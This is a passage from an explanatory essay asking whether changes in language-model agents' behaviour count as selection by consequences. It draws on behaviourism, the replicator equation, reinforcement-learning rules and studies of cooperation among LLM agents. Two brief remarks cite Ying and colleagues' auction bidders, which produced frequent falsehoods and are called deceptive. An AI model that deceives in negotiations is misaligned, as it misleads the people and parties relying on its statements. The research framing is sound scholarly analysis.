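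On this reply, an individual's learning can still be called selection, but selection may explain very little in a given case. If a rat had pressed 68 times in 100 before it received a pellet, reinforcement could account only for the rise from 68 to 70. Language models are often in that position, because training on large amounts of text has already given them a wide range of behaviour. For the bidders that Ying and colleagues studied, for example, the main thing to explain is the high rate of falsehoods before any feedback.

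### Whether a repeated press is a copy

When DNA replicates, each old strand serves as a template for a new one. A rat's lever presses are not copied from one another in this way. The fiftieth press comes no more from the forty-ninth than from the twelfth, and if the rat presses harder than usual once, no particular later press inherits the extra force. Heredity therefore cannot be measured, because no press has an identifiable parent.

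Baum answers that this demands too much. Darwin knew nothing of DNA, and his theory needed only that traits tend to recur from one generation to the next. A biologist who had studied learning before genetics might have treated recurrence as the normal case and template copying as a special one. For Baum, it's enough that pressing recurs with slight variations, and does so more often when it produces food.

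One could also look for copying in whatever part of the nervous system makes a press possible, rather than in the behaviour itself. Baum concedes that too little is known to identify the mechanism in animals. In a language-model agent the mechanism can be inspected, and whether it copies anything depends on how the agent is built. A program that pastes a saved strategy into every later prompt copies it word for word, whereas a training algorithm that raises the probability of an action changes the weights that produce later actions, without copying anything.

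The looser definition has a drawback. *Operant Learning and Selectionism*, behaviour analyst Richard Malott's commentary on the paper by Hull and colleagues, accepts that responses can replicate in time as organisms replicate in space. But it warns against taking the parallel too literally, and it separates analogous processes, which have the same effect, from homologous ones, which also share a mechanism. Learning and biological evolution are only analogous in this sense, so results that depend on the mechanism don't carry over. For example, biologists can trace a mutation through a family tree, but they can't do the same for presses because presses have no family tree.

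Recurrence is thus a reasonable basis for calling learning a form of selection by consequences, as long as the author avoids the terms "parent", "offspring" and "lineage". This condition is strict, because those terms often make an evolutionary claim about agents sound informative.

### An argument that turns the analogy against Darwin

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini accepted the parallel but drew the opposite conclusion. In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), they argued that Skinner's theory and the theory of natural selection have the same form, in which something generates variants more or less at random and the environment filters them. Psychologists abandoned Skinner's theory as a general account of learning, largely because it neglected the internal structure of the mind. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini thought that the theory of natural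 selection neglects the internal structure of organisms in the same way and should also be abandoned.

They also raised a problem about traits that always occur together. Suppose a lamp hangs directly above the lever, so that the rat approaches the light every time it presses. Food follows both acts, so counting them cannot show whether the food selected pressing or approaching the light. They argued that natural selection faces the same difficulty whenever two traits go together in a population.

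The lamp problem is real, but there is a practical way to solve it: move the lamp. If the rat stays at the lever, food had reinforced pressing, and if it follows the lamp, food had reinforced approaching the lamp. Biologists can often separate traits similarly, by experiment or by finding populations in which one trait occurs without the other. Where nobody has separated them, the right conclusion is that the cause is unknown, not that there is none.

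Two theories can have the same form and rest on different evidence. Skinner's theory could be wrong about human language and right about lever presses, and neither result would affect the theory of natural selection. The RNA experiments that Lewontin described do not depend on any view of how rats learn. Likewise, the extensive evidence for natural selection does not support the claim that an agent's behaviour changed because of its consequences; that claim needs evidence from the agent.

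### A test of legitimacy

The accounts differ on copying, but they agree on enough to give a usable test. An author may describe a change in one agent's behaviour as selection by consequences if three conditions hold:

1. There are identifiable variants, meaning different ways of acting in the same kind of situation that an observer could tell apart and count.
2. The agent tries them, and something follows.
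3. What follows changes how often each variant recurs.

The third condition is causal, and a rising curve does not establish it. The standard check in animal research is a yoked control, a second rat that receives pellets whenever the first does, regardless of its own behaviour. If both rats end up pressing equally often, food made them more active but did not select pressing. The control also addresses Staddon's observation that merely presenting a reinforcer changes behaviour.

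The ten fishing agents from the earlier example show why the condition matters. Their catches vary and have consequences, so the first two conditions hold. But an agent that reads a list of rising numbers may simply continue the pattern. If it would have taken 8 units whatever the earlier catches had earned, its choice did not result from selection by consequences.

Learning that passes the test can be described as selection among acts, and the description should name the acts, as in "reinforcement selected lever pressing among the agent's actions". Passing does not justify saying "the agents evolved", because that describes a change in a population of agents. Skinner would also have warned about the phrase "selection pressure", because it makes selection sound like a force that pushes behaviour into a new shape, when there is only a record of variants and what followed each of them.

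### Three agents and one lever

In a text-based version of the box, a language-model agent could press a lever, search the room or wait on each turn, and each press would yield one unit of food. Three such agents might all end up pressing on most turns, but through different processes.

A training algorithm updates the weights of one agent. The program runs it through many episodes, lets it choose actions at random according to its current probabilities, and compares the food each action earned with the average. It then adjusts the weights so that actions with above-average results become more probable. Pressing might start at 2 percent of turns and reach 70. The variants are the actions, the agent has tried them, and the food changed how often they recur, so this agent passes. (For some learning rules, the match with natural selection is exact enough to write down as the replicator equation.)

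It also closely fits Skinner's picture of learning. He held that experience changes a person, who then behaves differently. He objected to the idea that people store copies of their experiences and look them up when they need to act. The trained agent likewise needs no record of its earlier presses.

Staddon's point still applies, because if the agent never pressed the lever, no food would follow and the algorithm would have nothing to strengthen. Not every weight update counts as selection, either. A developer could train the model on written examples of other agents pressing levers. This would change its weights and make it press more, but the model wouldn't have tried anything or experienced any consequences.

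The next agent runs on a frozen model and keeps strategies that worked. After each episode it writes a short note, such as "press the lever every turn". The program saves the note to a file if the agent gained food, deletes it otherwise, and adds the saved notes to later prompts. This agent also passes, because its strategies vary, it has tried them, and their results determine which ones stay in the file to guide it.

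Skinner's objection to the storage metaphor does not hold for this agent, because the agent does consult a store. In this respect it is more like his third level, culture, since he allowed that cultures literally store their practices in documents and other products. This difference in mechanism does not affect the test.

Whether results affect later behaviour matters more than what the program stores. A program might save every episode, successful or not, and leave the model to infer from the record that pressing is rewarded. The agent would still meet the standard if a record with different results would have changed how often it pressed. The customer-service agent tested by Shao and colleagues, which came to favour refunds after one earned a high rating, probably meets the standard too, but confirming this would require testing a version with altered ratings.

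The last agent reads the rules before its first turn and learns that each press yields food. It reasons that it needs food, and presses. Such an agent might press on 100 percent of first turns, compared with 2 percent for an agent without the rules, but no press has yet had any consequence. The agent meets the first condition, since pressing, searching and waiting are distinct options, but fails the other two. It has adapted in context without selection by consequences.

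*Operant Learning and Selectionism* makes the same distinction for people. A rat presses a lever more when water follows at once, and a scholar may write more commentaries when publication follows months later. Malott calls the scholar's case a "rule-governed analog to reinforcement", despite the resemblance, because it depends on language. Skinner also kept the two apart, writing that showing or telling people what to do introduces new forms of behaviour, after which "we must wait for selection to occur".

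The rule-reading agent may have tried its options in thought, which Campbell's account allows for as a kind of selection. A model's written reasoning may well list several plans and reject all but one. But the model would have chosen among them by predicting the outcome, and its prediction could have been wrong. The environment did not select pressing, because it had not yet responded when the agent chose.

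Training, which may have included reinforcement, gave the model its ability to reason, and this helps explain why the agent can use a rule at all. But the training took place before the run, so it cannot explain why the agent presses in this box and not in one with different rules.

Baum discusses a similar alternative to selection in human culture. Some psychologists hold that people have built-in mechanisms that turn each environment into a particular behaviour, and others have compared this to a jukebox, which plays whichever record someone requests. Baum rejects this account for people, partly because cultures change even when their surroundings stay constant. It is much harder to dismiss for a frozen model, because the same prompt always gives the same probabilities, and a new prompt may only call up behaviour that training put there. Anyone who claims that consequences selected a frozen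 model's behaviour has to rule out this explanation first.

Whether learning counts as selection depends on the particular change, so the answer can differ between two moments in one agent's life. Once the rule-reading agent has pressed the lever and received food, the consequences may begin to control how often it presses. They have done so if the agent soon gives up after the lever stops working, but not if it keeps pressing because, according to the rules, pressing still yields food.

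The bidders in the experiment by Ying and colleagues fall between the note-keeping agent and the rule-reading one. Feedback could count against a bidder's old strategy, but the bidder wrote the new one by reflection and adopted it before it had produced any results. If there had been another round, and bidders had kept the rewrites that won and discarded the rest, the experiment would have included selection by consequences among strategies.

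## Where the equations of learning and selection match

For some learning rules, an agent's probabilities of choosing each action provably change, on average, by the same equation as the shares of competing types in a population under natural selection. We therefore can't tell from a curve that fits the equation whether learning or selection produced it. The proof covers only agents that follow such a rule, and language-model agents may not.

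### The replicator equation

The standard equation for selection among types that copy themselves exactly is the replicator equation:

ẋᵢ = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is type i's share of the population, and ẋᵢ is the rate at which that share changes. The type's fitness, fᵢ, is how fast it multiplies, and f̄ is the average fitness of the population. A type gains share if its fitness is above average and loses share if it is below. A type with a share of zero stays at zero, because the equation has no mutation.

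Where generations are separate, a similar formula gives the share in the next one:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ fᵢ / f̄

Suppose that 50 of 100 fishing agents always take a lot and leave 0.8 copies each on average, while the other 50 always take little and leave 0.5. The next generation has 40 agents that take a lot and 25 that take little. The share that takes a lot rises to 40/65, or 0.615, an increase of about 0.115. The population has shrunk, but the formula describes only shares, so fitnesses of 8 and 5 would give the same result.

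### A learner that follows Cross's rule

In 1973 the economist John Cross published a simple rule for learning from reward. The agent has a probability pᵢ for each action. It picks an action at random according to these probabilities, receives a payoff u between 0 and 1, and adjusts them:

- The probability of the action it took rises by u(1 − pᵢ).
- The probability of every other action j falls by u·pⱼ.

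A payoff of 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a payoff of 1 makes the agent certain to repeat the action. The agent needs to know only which action it took and the payoff it received. Any payoff above 0 makes the action more likely, even if the action is a poor one. But if two actions start out equally likely, the one with the higher payoff gains more when the agent takes it, so on average the probabilities shift towards the better actions.

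To find the average effect, let Uᵢ be the mean payoff of action i, and let Ū be the agent's overall mean payoff, which is the sum of pⱼUⱼ over all actions. The expected change in pᵢ over one round follows in four steps:

1. With probability pᵢ the agent takes action i, and pᵢ rises by Uᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on average. This contributes pᵢUᵢ(1 − pᵢ).
2. With probability pⱼ it takes some other action j, and pᵢ falls by Uⱼpᵢ on average. Over all the other actions, this contributes −pᵢ × (the sum of pⱼUⱼ for j ≠ i).
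3. The total is pᵢ[Uᵢ − pᵢUᵢ − (the sum of pⱼUⱼ for j ≠ i)].
4. The two subtracted terms add up to Ū, so the expected change is pᵢ(Uᵢ − Ū).

This is the right-hand side of the replicator equation, with probabilities in place of shares and payoffs in place of fitness.

Suppose one agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each action, and the payoffs are 0.8 for "take much" and 0.5 for "take little". Its mean payoff is 0.65, so the expected change in the probability of taking much is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.65) = 0.075. The population of fishing agents shifted by 0.115 with the same numbers because the formula for generations also divides by mean fitness, and 0.075/0.65 is about 0.115. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) explains that this division changes how fast a population moves along its path but not the path itself.

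If the agent takes much, the probability jumps from 0.5 to 0.9, and if it takes little, the probability drops to 0.25. The average of these changes, +0.4 and −0.25, is 0.075, but no single round produces a change of that size, so one learner's actual course could look nothing like the equation's smooth curve.

The solution is to multiply every adjustment by a small step size s. The probabilities then take many rounds to move far, so good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that the learner converges to the replicator equation in the limit, and called this a "non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory". Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the exact conditions: s goes to zero, time stretches in proportion to 1/s, and the match holds over any fixed,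 finite interval of that stretched time. With s = 0.01, the equation predicts that the fishing agent will need about 730 rounds to go from 0.5 to 0.9.

Related learning rules match the replicator equation only partly. In the working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin also considered a learning model that does not meet their conditions. The replicator equation still described part of how the model changed over time, but there was also a second effect, "probability matching". In psychology, this term means choosing each option about as often as it succeeds, instead of settling on the best one.

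### Bayes' rule as selection

Bayes' rule states how to revise the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Suppose someone thinks a fish stock is equally likely to be shrinking or stable. A poor catch has a probability of 0.8 if the stock is shrinking and 0.5 if it is stable. After one poor catch, the probability that the stock is shrinking rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.65, or 0.615. This is the same calculation as for the two types of fishing agent, with the hypothesis in place of the type and the likelihood P(E | H) in place of fitness.

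Harper and Shalizi independently noticed this match in 2009, Shalizi in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009). Shalizi describes updating as natural selection "without variation, in a fluctuating environment". The environment fluctuates because each new observation favours different hypotheses. There is no variation because the rule never adds a hypothesis, so one that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero however well it would have fitted the evidence. Harper adds that Bayes' rule is a special case of the replicator formula. The replicator formula is more general because it allows a type's fitness to depend on how common the other types are, whereas the likelihood of the evidence under one hypothesis doesn't depend on the probabilities of the others.

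Some researchers have concluded from the match that evolution is a kind of Bayesian learning. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, objects that the match holds only for selection without mutation in infinitely large populations, whereas real evolution also includes mutation and random changes in small populations. Following Shalizi, he also stresses that a process can follow the replicator equation without being Bayesian. Bayesian updating follows it, but so do many other processes in which quantities grow in proportion to their size and are then converted into shares of a total.

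Shares of money can change in the same way. If someone puts $100 into each of two funds, and the funds are later worth $80 and $50, the first fund's share of the total has risen from 0.5 to 0.615, although neither fund has reproduced, learned or weighed any evidence.

*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) points out that in some models the players themselves use Bayes' rule to work out an opponent's strategy, and selection then acts on these players in the usual way. Evidence that an agent updates its beliefs correctly therefore doesn't show what happens to the population.

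### Several learners with imperfect memory

The fishing learner faced fixed payoffs, but in a society each agent's payoffs depend on what the others are learning. Sato and Crutchfield (2002) derived equations for this case in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*. Each agent keeps a running score for every action. The score grows with the rewards from that action and loses a fraction α of its value at each step, so α is the rate of forgetting. The agent favours actions with high scores, and β sets how strongly.

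If the agents interact many times between adjustments, the probability of each action changes according to

ṗᵢ = pᵢ[β(Rᵢ − R̄) + α Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/pᵢ)]

Rᵢ is the average reward for action i against the other agent's current behaviour, and R̄ is the average of Rᵢ over the agent's own actions. The part with β is the replicator equation. The part with α moves the probabilities back towards equality, because an agent that forgets its past rewards loses its reasons for preferring one action. The other agent's equation has the same form, and the two equations are coupled because each agent's probabilities determine the other's rewards.

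With fixed rewards of 0.8 and 0.5 and β = 1, an agent that never forgets moves towards taking much every time. An agent with a forgetting rate α of 0.1 settles at taking much about 95 percent of the time, and one with α of 0.3 at about 73 percent. Garrido-Merchán describes the corresponding term in another learning rule, Boltzmann Q-learning, as acting like mutation because it keeps rare actions from disappearing. In the memory model, however, forgetting has this effect, and no altered copies are made.

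Sato and Crutchfield applied the equations to two agents playing rock-paper-scissors. In equilibrium, each agent would choose each action a third of the time. Instead, if the agents forgot slowly, their mix of actions could cycle regularly or change chaotically without ever repeating, depending on the rewards for ties. Neither agent knew it was playing a game, and each responded only to its own rewards. A log of two such agents might look like an evolutionary arms race, even though the same two agents were learning throughout.

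### What the match leaves out

The same quantities stand for different things in each process:

| In the equation | Selection on agents | Learning by Cross's rule | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The population | Many agents | One agent's action tendencies | One observer's hypotheses |
| A share | Fraction of agents of one type | Probability of one action | Probability of one hypothesis |
| Fitness | Number of copies or offspring | Reward | Likelihood of the evidence |
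| A growing share | A type leaves more copies than average | The agent repeats an action more often | The observer becomes more confident |

In the learning case, no agent reproduces. If the program replaces a fishing learner that has reached 0.9, its replacement starts at 0.5. Vidal's *Learning in Multiagent Systems* similarly warns against applying replicator results directly to societies of software agents, because people who build such agents do not usually expect them to replicate.

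If a learner follows the replicator equation closely, theorems about the equation's resting points also apply to the learner. These include results about evolutionarily stable strategies, which are stable resting points of the equation. A researcher could therefore use the term "evolutionarily stable strategy" for learning agents without claiming that they evolved, but would first have to write down the payoffs and show that the agents follow a suitable learning rule. Ying and colleagues applied the term to deceptive bidders but did not test for such a rule.

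A whole population can also change by learning alone. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) models an infinitely large population of Cross learners that can cooperate or defect. Defection always gives a higher payoff, and the population moves to defecting with high probability even though no agent is replaced. A graph of this change would look like one produced by selection.

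The resemblance is not perfect, because populations with the same average probability can learn at different speeds. For the fishing payoffs, the expected change in one learner's probability of taking much is 0.3 × p(1 − p). If every agent is at 0.5, the average rises by 0.075. If half are at 0.1 and half at 0.9, the average is still 0.5 but rises by only 0.027. *Reinforcement learning in population games* (Lahkar and Seymour, 2013) therefore tracks the whole distribution of probabilities among Cross learners and treats the ordinary replicator equation as a special case.

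At the extreme, half the agents always take much and half never do. Cross learners would then stop learning, because they never try an action with a probability of zero. The average probability of taking much would stay at 0.5 indefinitely, while selection with the same payoffs would raise it to 0.615 in one generation. Learning and selection match most closely when the variation is within each agent rather than between agents.

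### Small steps and limited time

Learners that take large steps can end up far from where the small-step limit predicts. Under the replicator equation, a population that starts evenly split always moves towards taking much. A learner using Cross's original rule, with no reduction in step size, can settle on taking little, because each time it takes little, it halves the probability of taking much. The chance that it takes little in every round is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875 and so on, or about 29 percent. With steps a hundredth as large, this is practically impossible.

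Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, show that long-run behaviour depends on how the steps shrink as well as on the expected motion. In a rule by Ido Erev and Alvin Roth, each action has a starting amount to which its rewards are added, and the agent chooses the action with probability equal to its share of the total. As the total grows, each new reward changes the probabilities less. With a single agent, this rule has zero probability of settling on an inferior action. A variant by W. Brian Arthur also takes ever smaller steps, and its expected motion also follows the replicator equation, but with some settings it can settle on an action that always gives less reward.

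Large steps cause a different problem when an action's payoff falls as more agents choose it. Suppose there are two fishing grounds, and the payoff at each is 1 minus the share of agents that fish there. At first 60 percent go to the north ground. With a large step size of 10, selection by births takes this share to 52 percent and then to 50, where the two payoffs are equal. Learners that use exponential weights overshoot. This common rule multiplies each action's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its payoff, and it takes the share at the north ground from 60 percent to 17, then 99, then 1.

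*On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) proves that such differences are general in simple two-action congestion games like this one. Selection by births converges for any step size, but exponential weights becomes unstable once the steps are large enough, and chaotic unless the two choices are symmetrical. Both approach the replicator equation as the steps shrink. An agent that rewrites its strategy after one bad round takes a very large step, so the equation may predict its behavior poorly.

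The fishing example has another complication: a real stock shrinks as agents take from it. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) notes that the classic results mainly concern games in which actions determine payoffs but do not change the environment. Researchers have extended the equations to changing environments, but the simple derivation for Cross's rule does not cover these.

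### Which learning rule language-model agents follow

Recent work gives little reason to think that frozen language models follow Cross's rule. One obstacle is that they usually start with information that a Cross learner lacks. For example, a prompt in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) lists every payoff in a repeated game. Action B earns the agent 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on what the other player does, and action A earns 4.2 or 4.4. Like the agent that read the rules of the lever box, an agent with this prompt can choose well in the first round, whereas a Cross learner would have to try both actions first.

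The most direct comparison comes from *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), in which language-model agents try to settle on a shared convention over as many as 1,000 rounds. The study predicted their choices with two rules. Reinforcement learning used only the agent's own recent payoffs. Fictitious play assumed that an agent forecasts its partner's choice from its partners' recent behaviour and picks the best response. Fictitious play predicted the choices better over most of the run.

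This is evidence against a rule that depends only on reward, but it isn't decisive. In a coordination game, the choice that paid off is usually the one the partners made, so the two rules often predict the same thing. If agents do follow fictitious play, the replicator equation does not describe them even for small steps, because they switch completely as soon as their forecast favours another action. A wider comparison would include hybrids of the two rules and models of players who reason about each other's reasoning, as *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) does.

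*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) also explains behaviour through forecasts. It argues that reasoning models update their beliefs about opponents by Bayes' rule and gradually learn to respond well to them. If so, the replicator formula describes how the agent's beliefs change, and each share is the probability of a hypothesis about the opponent. How often the agent cooperates or defects need not follow the same curve.

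*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) derived update equations from the agents' written reasoning, rather than from a classical rule, and then fitted them to the agents' actions. These equations include the number of rounds left and how far opponents depart from cooperation. Cross's rule has no term for either. Because an equation built from a set of runs will tend to fit those runs, it needs testing on new ones.

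*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) describes each model's play as a finite automaton, a fixed set of instructions for what to do after each move by the other player. This can identify a model's strategy without showing that the model learned anything. For example, a player that always copies its opponent's last move may act differently from round to round while following the same strategy throughout.

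Some agents show no sign of learning. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) measured how far bids deviated from a benchmark over 15 rounds of auctions. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, the average deviation was 0.2523 in the first five rounds and 0.2524 in the last five. In second-price auctions, it rose from 0.128 to 0.145, which could easily be chance. Fifteen rounds may be too few to detect slow learning, but these results show no clear change that a learning rule could explain.

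Similar averages are weak evidence of a shared rule. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) had 18 language-model agents choose routes through a network for 40 rounds, and compared them with two standard algorithms, multiplicative weights (a close relative of exponential weights) and EXP3 (which uses only the payoff of the chosen route). In one game, the agents had about the same average routes and payoffs as the algorithms but switched routes far less often. In the other, the agents were closer to equilibrium than the algorithms were on all four measures. The researchers used one setting for each algorithm and the prompt format that had brought the agents closest to equilibrium, so other settings might have reduced the differences.

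The replicator equation is safest to use when a system's code contains a suitable rule. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) comes close. A language model assesses which routes gave travellers a good experience, and a separate learning rule adjusts the probability of each route. "Fitness" here is the model's assessment of a trip, which may differ from the travel time. If each adjustment is small, the replicator equation can predict how route choices will shift.

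## When agents copy one another within a run

Learning and selection can happen in the same step when agents copy each other. Suppose five of the ten fishing agents follow the written rule "take 3" and five follow "take 8", so the average catch is 5.5. After each round, one agent compares its earnings with another's and copies the other's rule if the other earned more. Once four of the "take 3" agents have switched, the average catch is (3 + 9 × 8) / 10 = 7.5. Those four agents learned from others, and selection spread the rule "take 8" from five agents to nine, although no agent was born or died.

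### Strategies as the population

If we count rules instead of agents, this example meets Lewontin's conditions. The rules vary, each copy matches its source word for word, and the rule that earns more gets more copies. Selection acts on the strategies, and the agents only carry them, just as a virus can evolve among patients who never have children.

A rule's success has to affect how far it spreads. If agents copied whichever rule was most common, "take 8" could spread because six agents happened to start with it, even if it earned less than other rules.

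Language-model agents often rewrite what they copy, which makes the process harder to classify. Suppose all ten agents now take 8, and each one that reads a neighbour's rule writes down a slightly higher number because it expects the others to do the same. The average rises to 9 and then 10. This second rise is guided, because the copying agents determine its direction. Selection plays no part in it, since no rule is doing better than another.

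Selection can still act on rules that agents rewrite, as it acts on mutations in biology, provided the new version resembles its source. Researchers can test for this resemblance by giving the same agent different rules to read. If it writes "take 4" after reading "take 3" and "take 9" after reading "take 8", it has inherited most of the rule, but if it writes "take 9" both times, it has inherited nothing.

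Selection can also act on notes that a program copies from one agent's memory into the memories of others, if it copies notes from successful agents more often. When all agents read a single shared file, each note reaches all of them at once, so selection can act on the notes only if the program keeps some and deletes others according to their results.

### Imitation without rewriting

The simplest case to analyse is copying without rewriting. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 people who each use an AI assistant. Each simulated user is an entry in a program, not a language model, and has two "genes": the model behind the assistant (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude, Collective or Selfish.

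Before the simulation began, the researchers had each model write 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games and turn them into code. A strategy can react to earlier rounds of a game, but no model learns or writes anything during the simulation. The games were:

- a public goods game, in which players keep one unit or contribute it, and the program doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players;
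- a collective risk game, in which everyone receives a benefit if at least half the players contribute;
- a common pool game, in which players draw on a stock that regrows, much like the fishing agents.

In each generation, every user plays four games of 20 rounds, in random groups of 4 or, in a separate experiment, of 64. Each user then looks at one other user, picked at random, and copies both genes with probability

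p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(π′ − π)))

Here π is the user's own payoff and π′ the other's, both scaled between 0 and 1. The selection strength β sets how much the difference matters, and the main experiments used β = 1. At that value, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time, a peer 0.1 ahead 52.5 percent of the time, and a peer ahead by the maximum of 1 73 percent of the time. Each gene then has a 0.25 percent chance of changing at random, which comes to between two and three mutations per generation across the population.

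Such a slight preference still accumulates over generations. If two types each have half the users and one earns 0.1 more, its share grows by about 1.25 percentage points in one generation. For small payoff differences, the rule follows the replicator equation, at half speed when β = 1.

Willis and colleagues ran each combination of game and group size 100 times, for 2,000 generations per run, and averaged the results over the last 100 generations. Welfare is the total payoff, scaled from 0 (the worst possible) to 100 (the best possible).

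| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65 | 4 |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57 | 23 |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91 | 15 |

In large groups, the Selfish attitude dominated every game, and everyone did poorly. Selection here acts on the combination of model and attitude. A user whose genes change draws a random strategy from the matching set, so an unusually good strategy cannot spread, however much its user earns.

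The new user's behaviour therefore resembles the old one's only as much as strategies in the same set resemble each other. In tests of the public goods game, Claude's strategies cooperated 68 percent of the time under the Collective attitude and 8 percent under the Selfish one. In the common pool game, Gemini's strategies cooperated 33 and 12 percent of the time. Copying an attitude therefore passes on more behaviour in the first case than in the second.

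The attitude's name can also mislead. When Willis and colleagues raised β to 4, the share of Collective users in small common pool groups fell from 56 to 12 percent, yet welfare rose from 91 to 94. By then 87 percent of users had Gemini with the Selfish attitude, and Gemini's Selfish strategies maintain the stock well in small groups. Reporting that "selfishness evolved" would correctly describe the attitude named in the prompt but wrongly suggest that the resource was in poor condition.

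Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why Collective users did better in small groups. By chance, some small groups contain only Collective users, and these groups prosper. If half the users are Collective, this happens in one in 16 groups of 4, and practically never in groups of 64. But the results barely changed when users played 16 games per generation instead of 4, which averages out lucky groupings. How much a player loses by cooperating may matter more. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of 4 but only about 3 percent in a group of 64.

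### Advice that newcomers rewrite

In an earlier experiment, the language models did the copying themselves. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents, all on the same model, play a donor game. Each starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the program pairs them up, one agent in each pair decides how much to give, and the other receives twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, so they can't return favours directly. But the donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, and what the recipient's partner in that round had given before.

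When the game ends, the six richest agents stay and six new ones replace the rest. The newcomers read the survivors' strategies and final scores, along with the instruction "Modify this advice to create your own strategy". This repeats for ten generations.

Over five runs with each model, average wealth, which rises with the amount agents give, grew across generations for Claude, changed little for Gemini and fell in every run for GPT-4o. Cooperation failed to develop in two of the Claude runs. First-generation agents in those runs gave 44 and 47 percent of their resources on average, compared with 50 to 54 percent in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a minimum of generosity at the start for cooperation to develop.

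They also argue that the setup meets the conditions for evolution, because strategies vary, newcomers receive them, and only the best half of the agents pass theirs on. The description is fair, but it doesn't show that selection caused the rise in giving. At least two other processes were also operating.

The agents could plan ahead. The system prompt told them all to maximize their own units and that "the best-performing half of agents will survive to the next generation", so they could start planning for survival in the first generation, before the program had removed anyone. Newcomers could also plan, and because they saw the scores, they could favour the advice that had earned most. So some of the choosing between strategies happened inside the model as it read.

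The other is a bias in how the model rewrites advice. In the best Claude run, newcomers often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, while in the best GPT-4o run they often gave less. If Claude tends to make any advice more generous, giving would rise even if the surviving half were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility but leave it for future work. This possible bias is one reason Pilgrim and colleagues included a neutral condition in their market.

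Vallinder and Hughes provide some direct evidence of selection. They compared how much surviving and eliminated agents had given, and found that selection favoured the more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run and two generations of the best GPT-4o run. They describe the effect as quite weak, and the comparison covers only one run per model.

Heredity is hard to measure here because all newcomers in a generation read the same six strategies and so have the same "parents". Differences between newcomers come from randomness in the model's output. One could still check whether the newcomers as a group resemble the six survivors more than the six agents that dropped out.

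A late strategy can also contain rules that never helped the agents using it. One tenth-generation Claude strategy includes a rule to donate more in the last 14 percent of rounds. Agents never learn how many rounds there are, so they cannot apply the rule, and it cannot have been selected for improving their results.

Newer models have produced a different ranking, although in another game. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had 12 agents with aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitudes play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. More successful attitudes were copied more often until one had taken over. Each run started with four agents of each kind, so each attitude would win a third of the time by chance. With GPT-5.4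 Mini and the standard prompt, the aggressive attitude won 2 percent of 500 runs and the cooperative one won 53 percent.

GPT-5.4 Mini was among the most cooperative models here, whereas OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4o, had been the least cooperative in the donor game. The Selfish version of GPT-5.4 Mini also made up 65 to 80 percent of users in two of the three large-group games run by Willis and colleagues. The games differ too much for any of these experiments to replicate another. In a two-player game, for instance, a player can punish the opponent that betrayed it, which is impossible in an anonymous group of 64. Which attitude spreads depends on the model, the game and the size of the group.

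### Agents that see results but not strategies

Newcomers in the donor game read the strategies they learn from, but the villagers in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) do not. These villagers fish in a shared lake, may pay to punish each other, and die if they run out of fish.

In one of the researchers' two versions, simple programs play the villagers, and a strategy is a short list of numbers that set, for example, how hard to fish and how large a catch is acceptable. Selection acts on these strategies because a villager copies the numbers of a more successful one, with a probability given by the same kind of formula as in the 512-user study. The program may then alter the copied numbers slightly.

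In the other version, language models play the villagers and don't copy strategies. Each villager sees its own strategy and the others' fishing effort and total payoff, but not their strategies, and then writes an updated strategy. It might notice that the richest neighbour fishes at an effort of 0.8 and do the same, but it has to come up with its own reasoning for that number. The villagers are learning within the run from other agents' results, and the new strategies have no identifiable parent.

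One text, the community's policy, does spread word for word. In every round, each villager proposes a policy, all of them vote, and the program shows the winning policy to everyone, so the proposals compete and only the winner is copied. The policies can also show descent with modification. In one village of DeepSeek-R1 agents, the policy at steps 10 and 20 was the same sentence recommending an effort of 0.6, and by step 30 it had gained a clause about helping poorer villagers. But because the villagers choose by vote, a policy could win because it sounds fair even if it leaves them with fewer fish.

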